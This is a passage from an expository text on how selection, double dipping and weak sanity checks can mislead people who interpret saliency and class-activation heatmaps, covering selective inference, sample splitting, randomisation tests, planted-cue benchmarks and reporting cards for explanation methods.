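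Reporting all ten maps restores the information. Eight hits and two misses multiply the odds by 4⁶ = 4,096, while five of each leave them unchanged. About eight hits are expected if the network uses the object and about two if it does not, so a full report of ten maps is much stronger evidence than one map. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's calculation to cases with several positive results. By their formula, at least five hits in ten maps would raise the belief to 97%. They warn that this works only if researchers report their results fully and without selection.

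### Maps that share their errors

Real heatmaps of one prediction are not independent, because they use the same network and often the same feature maps, and this reduces the effect of selection. At the last layer of a ResNet, for example, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM give the same map, so choosing the best of the three is the same as making one map, and the belief stays at 80%. If ten methods fell into three groups, and the methods in each group always gave the same map, the researcher would effectively have three attempts, and the belief would be 67%.

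It is hard to say where real methods lie between these extremes. The colonoscopy study reported how often each method's peak missed the polyp, but those rates alone do not show whether the methods missed it in the same images. A researcher who also varies the layer or the checkpoint probably gets more varied maps, and so more real chances of a hit, than one who only tries several methods closely related to Grad-CAM.

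Shared errors also weaken the evidence from a full report. Eight hits from ten near-copies multiply the odds by less than 4,096, because most of the hits repeat the same observation.

Ioannidis has a second formula that works whether or not the attempts are independent. It uses only the share of unwelcome results that end up as welcome ones, by whatever route. If the researcher replaces half of all misses with hits, a hit appears with probability 0.9 when the network uses the object and 0.6 when it does not. The belief then rises to 60%. This version does not require counting the attempts, but it assumes that unwelcome maps are equally easy to replace in both cases, which may be wrong.

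### Double dipping

In statistics, "double dipping" means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), a review of methods for dealing with double dipping, traces complaints about it to the 1940s. In 1992 the statistician Leo Breiman called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

One of their simulations picks the largest of several noisy measurements and puts an ordinary 90% confidence interval around it. The interval contained the true value in fewer than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets when the data had no real signal, but in 89% when the signal was strong, close to the intended 90%. Selection therefore weakens the evidence most when the candidates are hard to tell apart, as competing CAM methods often are.

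The same thing happens when a researcher picks the method with the best metric score. Suppose ten methods all have a true average score of 0.50, and the researcher estimates each score from a small set of images, with an independent random error of about 0.05. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.58 on average, but the method that received it still has an expected score of 0.50 on new images.

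This is a case of the multiple comparisons problem. If a test with a 5% false-positive rate is run ten times on pure noise, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of ten tests needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. The correction works even if the tests are related, but the researcher has to count all of them.

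Double dipping can also occur within a single heatmap. Suppose a network has learned to respond to bright spots in brain scans. In a healthy scan, random noise makes one patch slightly brighter than the rest, and the heatmap highlights it. A researcher then tests whether the highlighted patch is unusually bright and finds that it is. The test adds no evidence, because the heatmap highlighted the patch for its brightness.

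### Selective inference for CAM regions

Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, developed a test that accounts for this. The test belongs to selective inference, a branch of statistics that adjusts for how the data led someone to a hypothesis.

They treat a scan as a true signal plus normally distributed noise, and compare it with a reference scan from a healthy person. The CAM region M contains every pixel whose heatmap value reaches a threshold that the user sets. The test statistic is

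T = (average pixel value in M in the scan) − (average pixel value in M in the reference scan).

The null hypothesis is that the two averages would be equal without the noise. A stricter version is that every pixel in the region has the same true value in both scans.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The naive p-value is calculated as if the region M had been chosen without looking at the scan. Under the null hypothesis, T would then follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2σ²/|M|, where σ² is the noise variance in one pixel and |M| is the number of pixels in M. But the network uses the scan to choose M and tends to pick regions where the noise looks like a signal, so naive p-values are too small.

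The selective p-value compares the scan only with hypothetical scans that would have produced exactly the same region. In a simplified example, T is measured in standard deviations, and the network highlights a region only if T is above 2. The observed value is 2.5. Pure noise gives 2.5 or more only 0.6% of the time, so the naive one-sided p-value is 0.006. But among pure-noise scans in which the network highlights the region, T reaches 2.5 in 27%, so the selective p-value is 0.27 and the result is unremarkable. If T were 4, the selective p-value would be 0.001, so a strong signal would still be significant after the correction.

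The distribution in this example is a truncated normal, which is a bell curve with the impossible values cut off and the rest scaled up to a total probability of 1. A real network has no such simple cut-off. Miwa and colleagues hold everything in the two scans fixed except T. Their software follows the network's calculations and finds every range of T for which the CAM region stays the same. It can solve for the boundaries of these ranges because convolution, ReLU and max pooling are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow straight lines between a finite number of bends. The software then cuts off the bell curve outside these ranges and calculates the p-value from what remains.

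They printed these results for individual brain scans:

| Scan | Null hypothesis | Naive p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour | Equal averages | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Tumour | Equal averages | 0.00 | 0.0002 |
| No tumour | Every pixel equal | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Tumour | Every pixel equal | 0.00 | 0.0015 |

The naive test found a significant region in all four scans, while the selective test found one only in the two with tumours. In another scan without a tumour, the naive p-value was 0.00 and the selective one 0.43. These few scans only illustrate the method. Simulations with 1,000 pairs of pure-noise images at each of four sizes provide better evidence. In these, the selective test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%, but the naive test did not.

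Later work has made the test easier to use. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2023) shortened the search by stopping it once the possible range of the p-value settles whether the result is significant. It also compared the CAM region with the rest of the same image, which removes the need for a reference scan. *si4onnx* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) turned the approach into a Python package that lets users compare a region with the rest of the image, its immediate surroundings or a reference image.

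The package's guide includes a CAM example on a 16-by-16 image of pure noise. The naive p-value is 0.09, the selective one is 0.43 and the Bonferroni-corrected one is 1. The Bonferroni correction is little use here because a heatmap could in principle highlight any combination of the 256 pixels, which makes 2²⁵⁶ possible regions. A result would need a naive p-value below about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁹ to count as significant.

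### Pixel values and what the network used

A significant result means that the pixels in the highlighted region differ from those in the comparison region, not that the network relied on the highlighted pixels. Suppose a network uses only a mark in the corner of a scan, and an unfaithful heatmap highlights the tumour. If the tumour is much brighter than healthy tissue, the selective p-value will be very small, and the test will appear to support the unfaithful map.

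A faithful map can also fail a test of average brightness, because the network may rely on a fine texture whose average brightness matches its surroundings. Similarly, a p-value of 0.78 for a healthy scan does not show that the heatmap was wrong about the network, which must have used something to reach its output.

Descriptions of these tests sometimes claim more than the tests can show. Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, applied the method to CAMs for brain-wave recordings. Their null hypothesis is that the average signal is the same in the highlighted and unhighlighted parts of a recording. They conclude that the test ensures that highlighted parts "reflect meaningful contributions", but a difference in the signal cannot establish a contribution to the network's output. They state the technical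 limits more clearly. The test needs a network that is piecewise linear or close to it, assumes normally distributed noise and takes longer on larger networks, and the user has to choose the quantity to compare.

The newest extension has the same restriction. In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps of microscope slides. A network gives each patch of tissue an "attention" score, which is the patch's weight in the diagnosis of the whole slide, and the test compares each high-scoring patch with a similar patch of normal tissue. The difference was significant for 3.7% of the 297 high-scoring patches on normal slides and 57% of the 1,962 on tumour slides.

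Hashimoto and colleagues note that high scores can come from staining artefacts, and they used slides from only one medical centre to limit differences in staining. An artefact absent from the normal reference slides could still pass the test, because it too differs from normal tissue.

Their simulations also show that double dipping does more harm when the selection is stricter. Ignoring the selection by attention score made little difference when the threshold was low enough to let many patches through. When they raised the threshold to a level that only 1 in 10,000 normal patches would reach, ignoring the selection greatly increased the number of false positives, because a stricter selection leaves more of the noise that happens to look like a signal.

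None of these tests corrects for trying several explanation methods. The selective p-value accounts only for the choice of region by one method with fixed settings. If a researcher runs the test on regions from ten methods and reports the smallest p-value, the false positive rate rises again. A Bonferroni correction would fix this if the researcher counted all ten tests. Changing the threshold until the result is significant causes the same problem.

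In principle, the calculation could also account for the choice among methods, but someone would have to write that choice as an exact rule. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this kind of selective inference is unsuitable after informal, unrecorded exploration. A researcher who looks through maps and keeps the one that "makes sense" has no rule to give the software.

### Separate images for choosing and reporting

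A simpler remedy is sample splitting: choose the method and settings on one set of images, fix them, and report the results on another. Neufeld and colleagues list two advantages over selective inference: the researcher can explore the first set in any way, and ordinary statistics work on the second.

Suppose a network does not use the object, and each of ten methods highlights it by chance in 20% of images. On a selection set of 20 images, each method averages four hits, but the best of the ten will have about seven. If the researcher picks that method and applies it to 20 new images, the expected number of hits is again four. With the probabilities from the first example, four hits and 16 misses are strong evidence that the network does not use the object.

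The selection set and the reporting set have to be independent. Scans of the same patient should go into the same set, since otherwise the researcher has already seen an image very similar to one in the reporting set. If the researcher changes the method after a disappointing result on the reporting set, that set becomes a second selection set.

Splitting the data leaves fewer images for evaluation. If half the images go into the selection set, a confidence interval from the other half is about 41% wider than one from all the images. That loss of precision is modest with thousands of photographs but more serious with 40 scans of a rare disease.

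Splitting the data also changes the claim a researcher can make. A reporting set can show how often a method's maps land on the object, but not whether one patient's map is right. Katsuoka and colleagues reject splitting for their own test because they want to assess a region in a single image, which cannot be divided into two independent samples in the ordinary way.

Neufeld and colleagues describe a technique, data thinning, that might avoid this problem. If a pixel has the value Y, with normal noise of known variance σ², the researcher draws extra noise ζ with variance σ²/4 and forms two new values, Y/2 + ζ and Y/2 − ζ. These values are independent, and each contains half the signal. A researcher could try any number of heatmap methods on one copy of the image and test the chosen region on the other. However, the maps would explain the network's response to a noisier image than the original,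 and the test would still be about pixel values.

Using separate sets of scans for selection and reporting cannot correct an error present in both. Suppose the network relies on the mark in every tumour scan, and one of the ten methods highlights conspicuous objects whatever the network uses, as Eigen-CAM often does. This method lands on the tumour in 90% of the selection scans, so the researcher chooses it, and it does the same in 90% of the reporting scans. The figure is accurate and not due to chance, but the method would have produced it whether or not the network used the tumour. The odds that the network uses the tumour are therefore multiplied by 0.9/0.9 = 1, and a 50% belief that it does should stay at 50%.

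A preference for plausible maps has the same effect. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, for instance, used separate images to choose the settings of SVD-Fusion CAM, but they still chose them by how well the maps matched human outlines. To find out whether a method would highlight the tumour regardless of what the network recognises, the researcher has to test it on a network that cannot recognise tumours, such as one with random weights.

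## Tests that can prove a heatmap wrong

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explanation methods on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If a method produces much the same heatmap for an untrained network as for a trained one, the heatmap cannot show what the trained network learned. The test does not require knowing which heatmap is correct, and its result does not depend on whether a heatmap looks right.

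### Random weights and random labels

The weight test starts with a trained network and its heatmap for one image. The software replaces the weights in the top layer, nearest the class scores, with random numbers and makes a new heatmap. It repeats this for each layer below until no learned weights remain. A second version randomises one layer at a time while all the others keep their learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues compared each new map with the original by several measures, including rank correlation and structural similarity.

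Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, failed because their maps showed no change however much of the network was random.

Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and one that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable with several groups of layers randomised. But the signs of the values were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost immediately. The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values. A pixel with the value 0 gets an importance of 0 whatever its gradient, so a bright object on a black background keeps its shape even if the gradient is pure noise.

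For the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, because the labels had no connection with the pictures. Grad-CAM's maps changed and became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class.

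Adebayo and colleagues warn that people cannot detect these failures by looking at the maps. An edge detector, which uses no network, made pictures strikingly like some of the saliency maps, and they say that anyone who reads its edges as an explanation risks confirmation bias. The researcher with the X-rays could make the same mistake, because a Guided Backpropagation map that neatly outlines the tumour might look the same for an untrained network.

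Grad-CAM passed less clearly than later papers tend to suggest. When the researchers measured structural similarity on their ImageNet network, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because randomising the top layers changes the weights on the feature maps but not the feature maps themselves. If most of the feature maps are strong over the bird, a random mixture of them will often be strong there too. Eigen-CAM is an extreme case. It doesn't use anything above the target layer, so its map cannot change until the randomisation reaches that layer.

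### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a comparison of trained and random networks because of the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network uses the digit and a random network also responds to it, so a good method could correctly highlight it for both. Similar maps would then not show whether the method works.

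They therefore designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one, each picture contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. A network trained on this task reached about 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one, so it passed. In another task, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and Guided Backpropagation again gave clearly different maps for the two networks.

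These results show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But the evidence is mainly example maps that the reader compares by eye, which is the habit the tests were meant to replace. The original failure still matters to someone explaining an ordinary ImageNet network. If an untrained copy gives the same map, the map is no evidence of what the network learned, whether the cause is the method or the task. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude, rightly it seems, that if both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation can pass a carefully designed test, passing is too weak a requirement to help anyone choose between them.

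How the weights are randomised also matters, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), which tested eight explanation methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank methods. The rankings conflicted with the results of a perturbation test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the areas with the highest scores in each map with blurred patches and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than both when the weights were randomised.

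They give two reasons for the conflict, and the first is that the randomisation test rewards noise. Structural similarity depends on how closely two maps vary together. Apart from small constants, one of its factors is

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²),

where σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B, and σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances. Suppose both variances are 0.04. Two smooth maps with a covariance of 0.02 score 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. Two maps of random dots have a covariance of about zero, so they score about 0. A lower similarity counts as a better result, so a map of random dots would beat almost any real method. Gradients are often noisy in deep networks, which helps explain why plain gradients do so well.

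The second reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful heatmap should not highlight the lake before or after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues also randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34. The class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, because a ResNet has connections that carry information around each block of layers. The heatmap hardly changed, which was correct because the network was still doing much the same thing.

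Strong signals also tend to stay strong under random weights. Suppose a unit in the network receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in the first group is at least five times as strong as any in the second. According to one theorem, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a positive output under random weights is at most about 6%.

Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should change when the network's behaviour does. They recommend treating the test as pass or fail, not using it to compare methods that both pass. A researcher who picks the method with the lowest similarity may be picking the noisiest one.

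### What a pass leaves open

A method that swapped hot and cold in perfectly faithful heatmaps would pass every randomisation test, because its maps would depend on the weights as much as the originals do. But they would highlight the areas the network used least.

Grad-CAM is an example of this gap. Draelos and Carin noted in 2020 that it had passed the tests, but it also highlighted the strip that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network could not use.

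Researchers sometimes conclude too much when a heatmap passes a randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with its own saliency maps and reports that randomising the weights changed the maps a great deal. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, unlike the output of an edge detector, but such maps can still mark the wrong region.

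### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some appeared significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper revised in 2026, compares this with explanation methods that find something in a random network. The saliency maps from 2018 are its earliest example for images. It also cites recent reports of the same failure in newer techniques for finding meaningful features or circuits inside a network.

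The paper separates four kinds of failure. The heatmap examples below are illustrations.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with seeds, data or settings, or lacks a correction for multiple comparisons | A researcher reports the best of ten maps as if it were the only one |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly | The network relies on the overall contrast of the scan, which has no location |
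| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either the tumour or the mark would be enough for the diagnosis, and each map shows one |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The number reported is about something else | Overlap with a tumour outline serves as evidence that the network used the tumour |

Ordinary statistics can deal with the first kind, and comparison with random networks helps with much of the fourth. The paper describes the third as the deepest problem, because using more images or seeds will not show which explanation is right.

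Its proposed test compares the trained network with many random ones. The researcher chooses a score for the explanation, calculates it for the trained network, and then applies the same method to B networks that lack the mechanism in question. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + B).

For a heatmap, the score could be the correlation between the heat in each patch and the change in the class score when the patch is covered. Selvaraju and colleagues found a correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM in 2016, which is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a researcher got the same figure, made 99 copies of the network with random weights, and found that three of them scored 0.254 or more. Then p = (1 + 3)/(1 + 99) = 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level, however many random networks are used. It also means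 that p can never be zero. At least 20 random networks are needed to get p below the usual 5% threshold, since the lowest possible value with 20 is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The test can also account for choosing among methods, provided the researcher follows an exact rule. If the rule is to try ten methods and keep the one with the highest score, the researcher has to do the same for every random network and compare the best scores. If 20 of the 99 random networks reach 0.254 with at least one of the ten methods, the p-value is 21/100 = 0.21, and the result that seemed significant no longer is.

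Besides random weights, the paper suggests other comparisons, such as randomising a single block of layers, applying a random rotation to the network's internal values, using a partly trained checkpoint, or shuffling the labels. Each tests something different. For example, if a method scores as well on a checkpoint from early in training, the result may be real but does not depend on anything the network learned later. The choice of comparison is another researcher degree of freedom, and the paper recommends that authors report it.

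The paper's experiments are on language models, not heatmaps. In one, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal values of BERT, an older language model. The classifier did much better than guessing at every layer. But when they repeated this with 100 random versions of BERT, no layer of the trained model gave significantly better results than the random versions. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers gave significantly better results. Much of the information was already in the words and was still present after they passed through the random layers.

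Images probably have the same problem. Studies of heatmaps often use a map of random values as a baseline, but the feature maps of a network with random weights already follow edges and bright objects. That network's heatmap may highlight a conspicuous tumour far more often than a map of random values would, so it is a harder and fairer baseline.

The paper itself calls a comparison with random networks "a low bar". The comparison also depends on choosing a score that matches the claim. If the score is overlap with the tumour outline, a small p-value means training made the maps land on tumours more often. That could happen even if the network relies on the mark, provided training also strengthened its response to tumours and the method is unfaithful.

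### Planting a cue

Randomisation can expose a method that ignores the network, but it does not show where the heat should be. Researchers can find that out by training a network on a cue they planted. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) created an early benchmark of this kind, with networks for which some features should matter more than others. Some of the methods tested were more likely than others to give importance to features that should have had little.

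It is hard to be sure that the network really uses the planted cue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an earlier experiment in which the background of each photograph perfectly predicted whether it showed a dog or a bird. A network trained on those photographs could classify them well from the animal alone, the background alone or both, although the experiment's designers had assumed that it relied only on the background. A heatmap that highlighted the animal might therefore have been correct.

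Zhou and colleagues avoided this by making the cue the only useful information in the images. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and trained networks to tell two species apart. First they reassigned the labels at random, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. Then they altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and left the others alone. A network could now get more than about half the test images right only by using the alteration, so a network that reached 95% had to be using it.

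The score was the percentage of a map's total importance that fell inside the altered area. This area included every place where the watermark could appear, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the negative class. A correct map should score nearly 100%, while a map that spread importance evenly would score the percentage of the image that the area covers.

They trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of changed colour and a stripe of noise. About 70 networks passed 95% accuracy. None of the five explanation methods, which included Grad-CAM, consistently placed close to 100% of the importance in the altered areas. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% in areas that covered an average of 40% of the image. That is better than an even spread, but almost a third of the importance still fell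 on parts of the image that could not have helped the network.

Averaged gradients cannot be the reason for Grad-CAM's misplaced heat, because the networks were ResNet-34s, on which Grad-CAM gives the same map as the original CAM. A more likely reason is that each cell in the last convolutional layer's grid draws on a wide area of the image.

Further experiments varied the conditions:

- **Accuracy.** As a network learned to use the cue during training, the share of importance on the cue should have risen. It did so clearly only for SHAP with watermarks.
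- **Visibility.** SHAP found large watermarks more easily than small ones, so it worked best on the marks that a person would be most likely to notice anyway. The other methods showed no consistent trend.
- **Absence.** The methods often detected a watermark better than they detected the lack of one. A heatmap may therefore mislead people about why a network gave a negative result.

The researchers also kept some of the original labels, so the bird regained some predictive value. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, to calculate how much importance the cue should receive. If 70% of the labels stayed the same and the network was nearly perfect, the cue should have received at least 80% of the importance. Many maps gave it a share outside the permitted range, including those from SHAP, which is based on Shapley values.

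Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone explains a real network, in which researchers train a network that must use a known cue and check whether the planned method finds it. The researcher with the X-rays could shuffle the labels, draw a small cross on the scans now labelled positive and train a new network. This would be a good way to choose among ten CAM methods, because the choice would not depend on what the researcher believes about the real network. The chosen method might still fail on a different network or with a different kind of cue.

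*AttributionLab* (2023) goes further by using fully synthetic test settings. It acknowledges that they may seem primitive compared with real data, but argues that a controlled environment is the right place to examine a method before using it. The artificial shapes that Domeniconi and colleagues used in 2026 also give up some realism for certainty.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

In a dry run, the researcher knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users who don't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they planted a shortcut in the images of one class: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background.

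They confirmed each shortcut by adding it to images without it that the network had put in another class. The share that switched to the shortcut's class is the network's "spurious score". If 90 of 100 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when someone pastes in the tag, the score is 0.90. They counted networks scoring above 0.85 as relying on the shortcut and those below 0.1 as normal.

The study compared four saliency methods, none of which produces class activation maps. The table gives the structural similarity between their maps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. The researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

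| Method | Hands: network uses tag | Hands: network ignores tag | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps resembled the ideal one even when the network ignored the tag. For the dogs, plain gradients matched it slightly better when the network ignored the tag than when it used it. Someone who saw heat on the tag would therefore have learned very little about whether the network relied on it. We would miss this if we looked only at the networks that use the tag, where the methods seem to work fairly well and Guided Backpropagation seems best. Structural similarity may exaggerate the problem, since two maps can match partly because both are blank in the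 same places.

These false alarms complicate the idea that an unexpected map is more trustworthy than an expected one. When a map highlights a tag, wanting to see a tumour can't explain the result, but the tag's sharp edges might.

The researchers then made maps of images without the tag, as a user who didn't suspect a shortcut might. They conclude that such maps do not reveal the shortcut, but their results support this less directly than the researchers suggest. For three of the methods, hand X-ray maps from the normal and shortcut networks did differ, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. However, a user usually wouldn't have a normal network for comparison, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. The background blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

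They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had not been told about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a shortcut network was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. For a normal network, it was 4 in both groups. The maps therefore seem to have raised some doubt about the shortcut network, but not enough to bring the median rating below the midpoint of the scale.

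Warning people about shortcuts did not lower the SmoothGrad group's rating of the shortcut network. After the warning, only the group that used TCAV rejected the network, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so it can test for a shortcut only after someone suspects it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. But even if the explanations contain the information, a person still has to notice it, and the user study suggests that people often do not.

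### Changing the cue itself

Once someone suspects that a network relies on a cue, the most direct test is to change the cue and measure the network's output. Zhou and colleagues describe comparing pairs of images that differ only in whether an artefact is present. The result does not depend on an explanation method, a layer or a colour scale. Suppose a scan contains a tumour and a suspect mark, and the network gives it a tumour probability of 0.90. Covering the mark lowers this to 0.15, while covering the tumour lowers it only to 0.88. A heatmap that highlights the tumour but not the mark is then wrong about what this prediction depended on.

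The researcher should test both cues, separately and together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of a system with two pathways, each sufficient to produce the output, in which removing either one changes nothing. The same could happen with a tumour and a mark:

| What the scan contains | Network uses only the tumour | Network uses only the mark | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
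|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and mark | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Tumour only | Positive | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Mark only | Negative | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Neither | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |

A researcher who only covers the mark on tumour scans cannot distinguish a network that uses only the tumour from one that responds to either the tumour or the mark, because both stay positive. Adding the mark to healthy scans distinguishes them, because only the second network turns positive. But that test alone would miss a network that responds only when both are present. The researcher can detect that network's reliance on the mark only by covering the mark on tumour scans. Real networks output degrees of confidence rather than a yes or no, so the researcher has to compare the sizes of the changes over many scans.

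Covering the mark with a grey square can give misleading results, as edits can in perturbation metrics, because the square is new to the network. One sensible control is to put the same square over an area that contains neither cue. If the output changes just as much, the square is probably the cause. Pasting in a real mark from another scan avoids the square but may leave visible edges, so the control should have similar edges.

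Some cues are hard to cover or paste. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may affect the whole image, leaving no patch to remove and no particular place for a heatmap to mark. A researcher could instead compare scans of similar patients from different machines, though other differences between the patients might affect the result.

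For a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise making heatmaps of images that contain it, for the class associated with it. A map of a healthy scan without the mark, or a map for the "no tumour" class, could miss a shortcut that the network uses all the time. Their false-alarm results are a reason to test the cue directly even when a map suggests that the network uses it. If changing the cue has no effect, that rules out only that cue.

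## Proposed remedies and the dispute over them

Researchers can test a cue directly only if they already suspect it, and they will probably keep making heatmaps to find cues to test or to illustrate papers. They disagree about how to keep bias out of the choice of method and settings. Some want authors to report more, others want to combine the maps so that nobody has to choose, and a few would stop using heatmaps for important decisions.

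### Reporting the choices

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Cards*, proposed a short standard document for each saliency method, similar to the model cards that developers publish for AI models. They reviewed 25 papers that introduced methods and 33 evaluations, and settled on ten attributes in three groups:

- **Methodology:** whether repeated runs give the same map, how much the map depends on settings, how much access to the network the method needs, how long it takes, and how easily people can understand what it calculates.
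- **Sensitivity:** whether the map responds properly to changes in the image, the target class and the network.
- **Perceptibility:** whether the map leaves out unnecessary features, and whether what people see in it matches the underlying numbers.

The researchers then interviewed nine people. Eight had used saliency methods, and all eight had chosen them for their popularity in earlier work, rarely considering how the methods differed. The ninth, a radiologist, worried that a software vendor might leave an important setting at an unsuitable value. MIT News' *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models* gives the example of Integrated Gradients, which normally gives black pixels no importance, although black areas of an X-ray can matter to a clinician.

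A card gives researchers reasons for choosing a method before they see any maps, which is better than choosing by popularity or appearance. But it doesn't record how a researcher used the method, and someone who already prefers one map can search the ten attributes for a respectable reason to keep it. The interviews showed that people found the cards useful, but did not show that the cards led to more faithful maps.

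In August 2026, Eshghi and colleagues proposed a "minimal evaluation card" for individual papers. Authors would report the model and layer, the target, the normalisation and threshold, the number of passes through the network, the metrics, and any outside help, such as a separate model that sharpens the map's outlines. The card covers most of the choices behind a heatmap, but not how many maps the authors made or how they picked the images. Without the number of maps, readers can't tell whether a map was fixed in advance or was the best of ten, which would make it much weaker evidence.

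In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 100 studies of AI for microscope slides. For Grad-CAM, they recommend reporting the target layer, running sanity checks, testing faithfulness with insertion and deletion, and checking that the maps stay stable across hospitals. They also recommend showing at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based map and describing any disagreement. Requiring both kinds makes it harder to publish only the convenient map, but a researcher could still try several of each kind and show only a pair that agrees. Innani and colleagues treat agreement between methods as stronger evidence, but this is justified only if the methods tend to make different errors.

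Disclosing the basic settings behind a map takes little space. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five networks to classify thyroid nodules. They state that their Grad-CAM maps come from the final feature stage of the network trained with seed 42 and are computed for the class that network predicted. Their figure includes a misclassified image and one on which the five networks disagreed. They also warn that the maps do not establish causal reasoning or explain the ensemble as a whole.

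They were stricter about the thresholds for recommending nodules for biopsy, which they chose on separate images and froze before testing the system on a second dataset. Researchers could fix heatmap settings in the same way.

### Whether disclosure binds anyone

A reporting rule works only if someone can tell when an author has broken it. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, examined how well an outside auditor could do this. They studied counterfactual explanations, not heatmaps. These explanations describe a change to the input that would have reversed the prediction, such as "with a higher income, you would have got the loan".

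Many such changes may be available for one person. If x is the person's data, F the set of models and 𝒜 the set of explanation methods, the available explanations are

E(x) = {A(f, x) : f in F, A in 𝒜}.

The provider states a criterion, such as changing as few features as possible, and ranks every explanation in E(x) by it. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first. This definition assumes that the criterion is sound and that the provider chose it without regard to the results.

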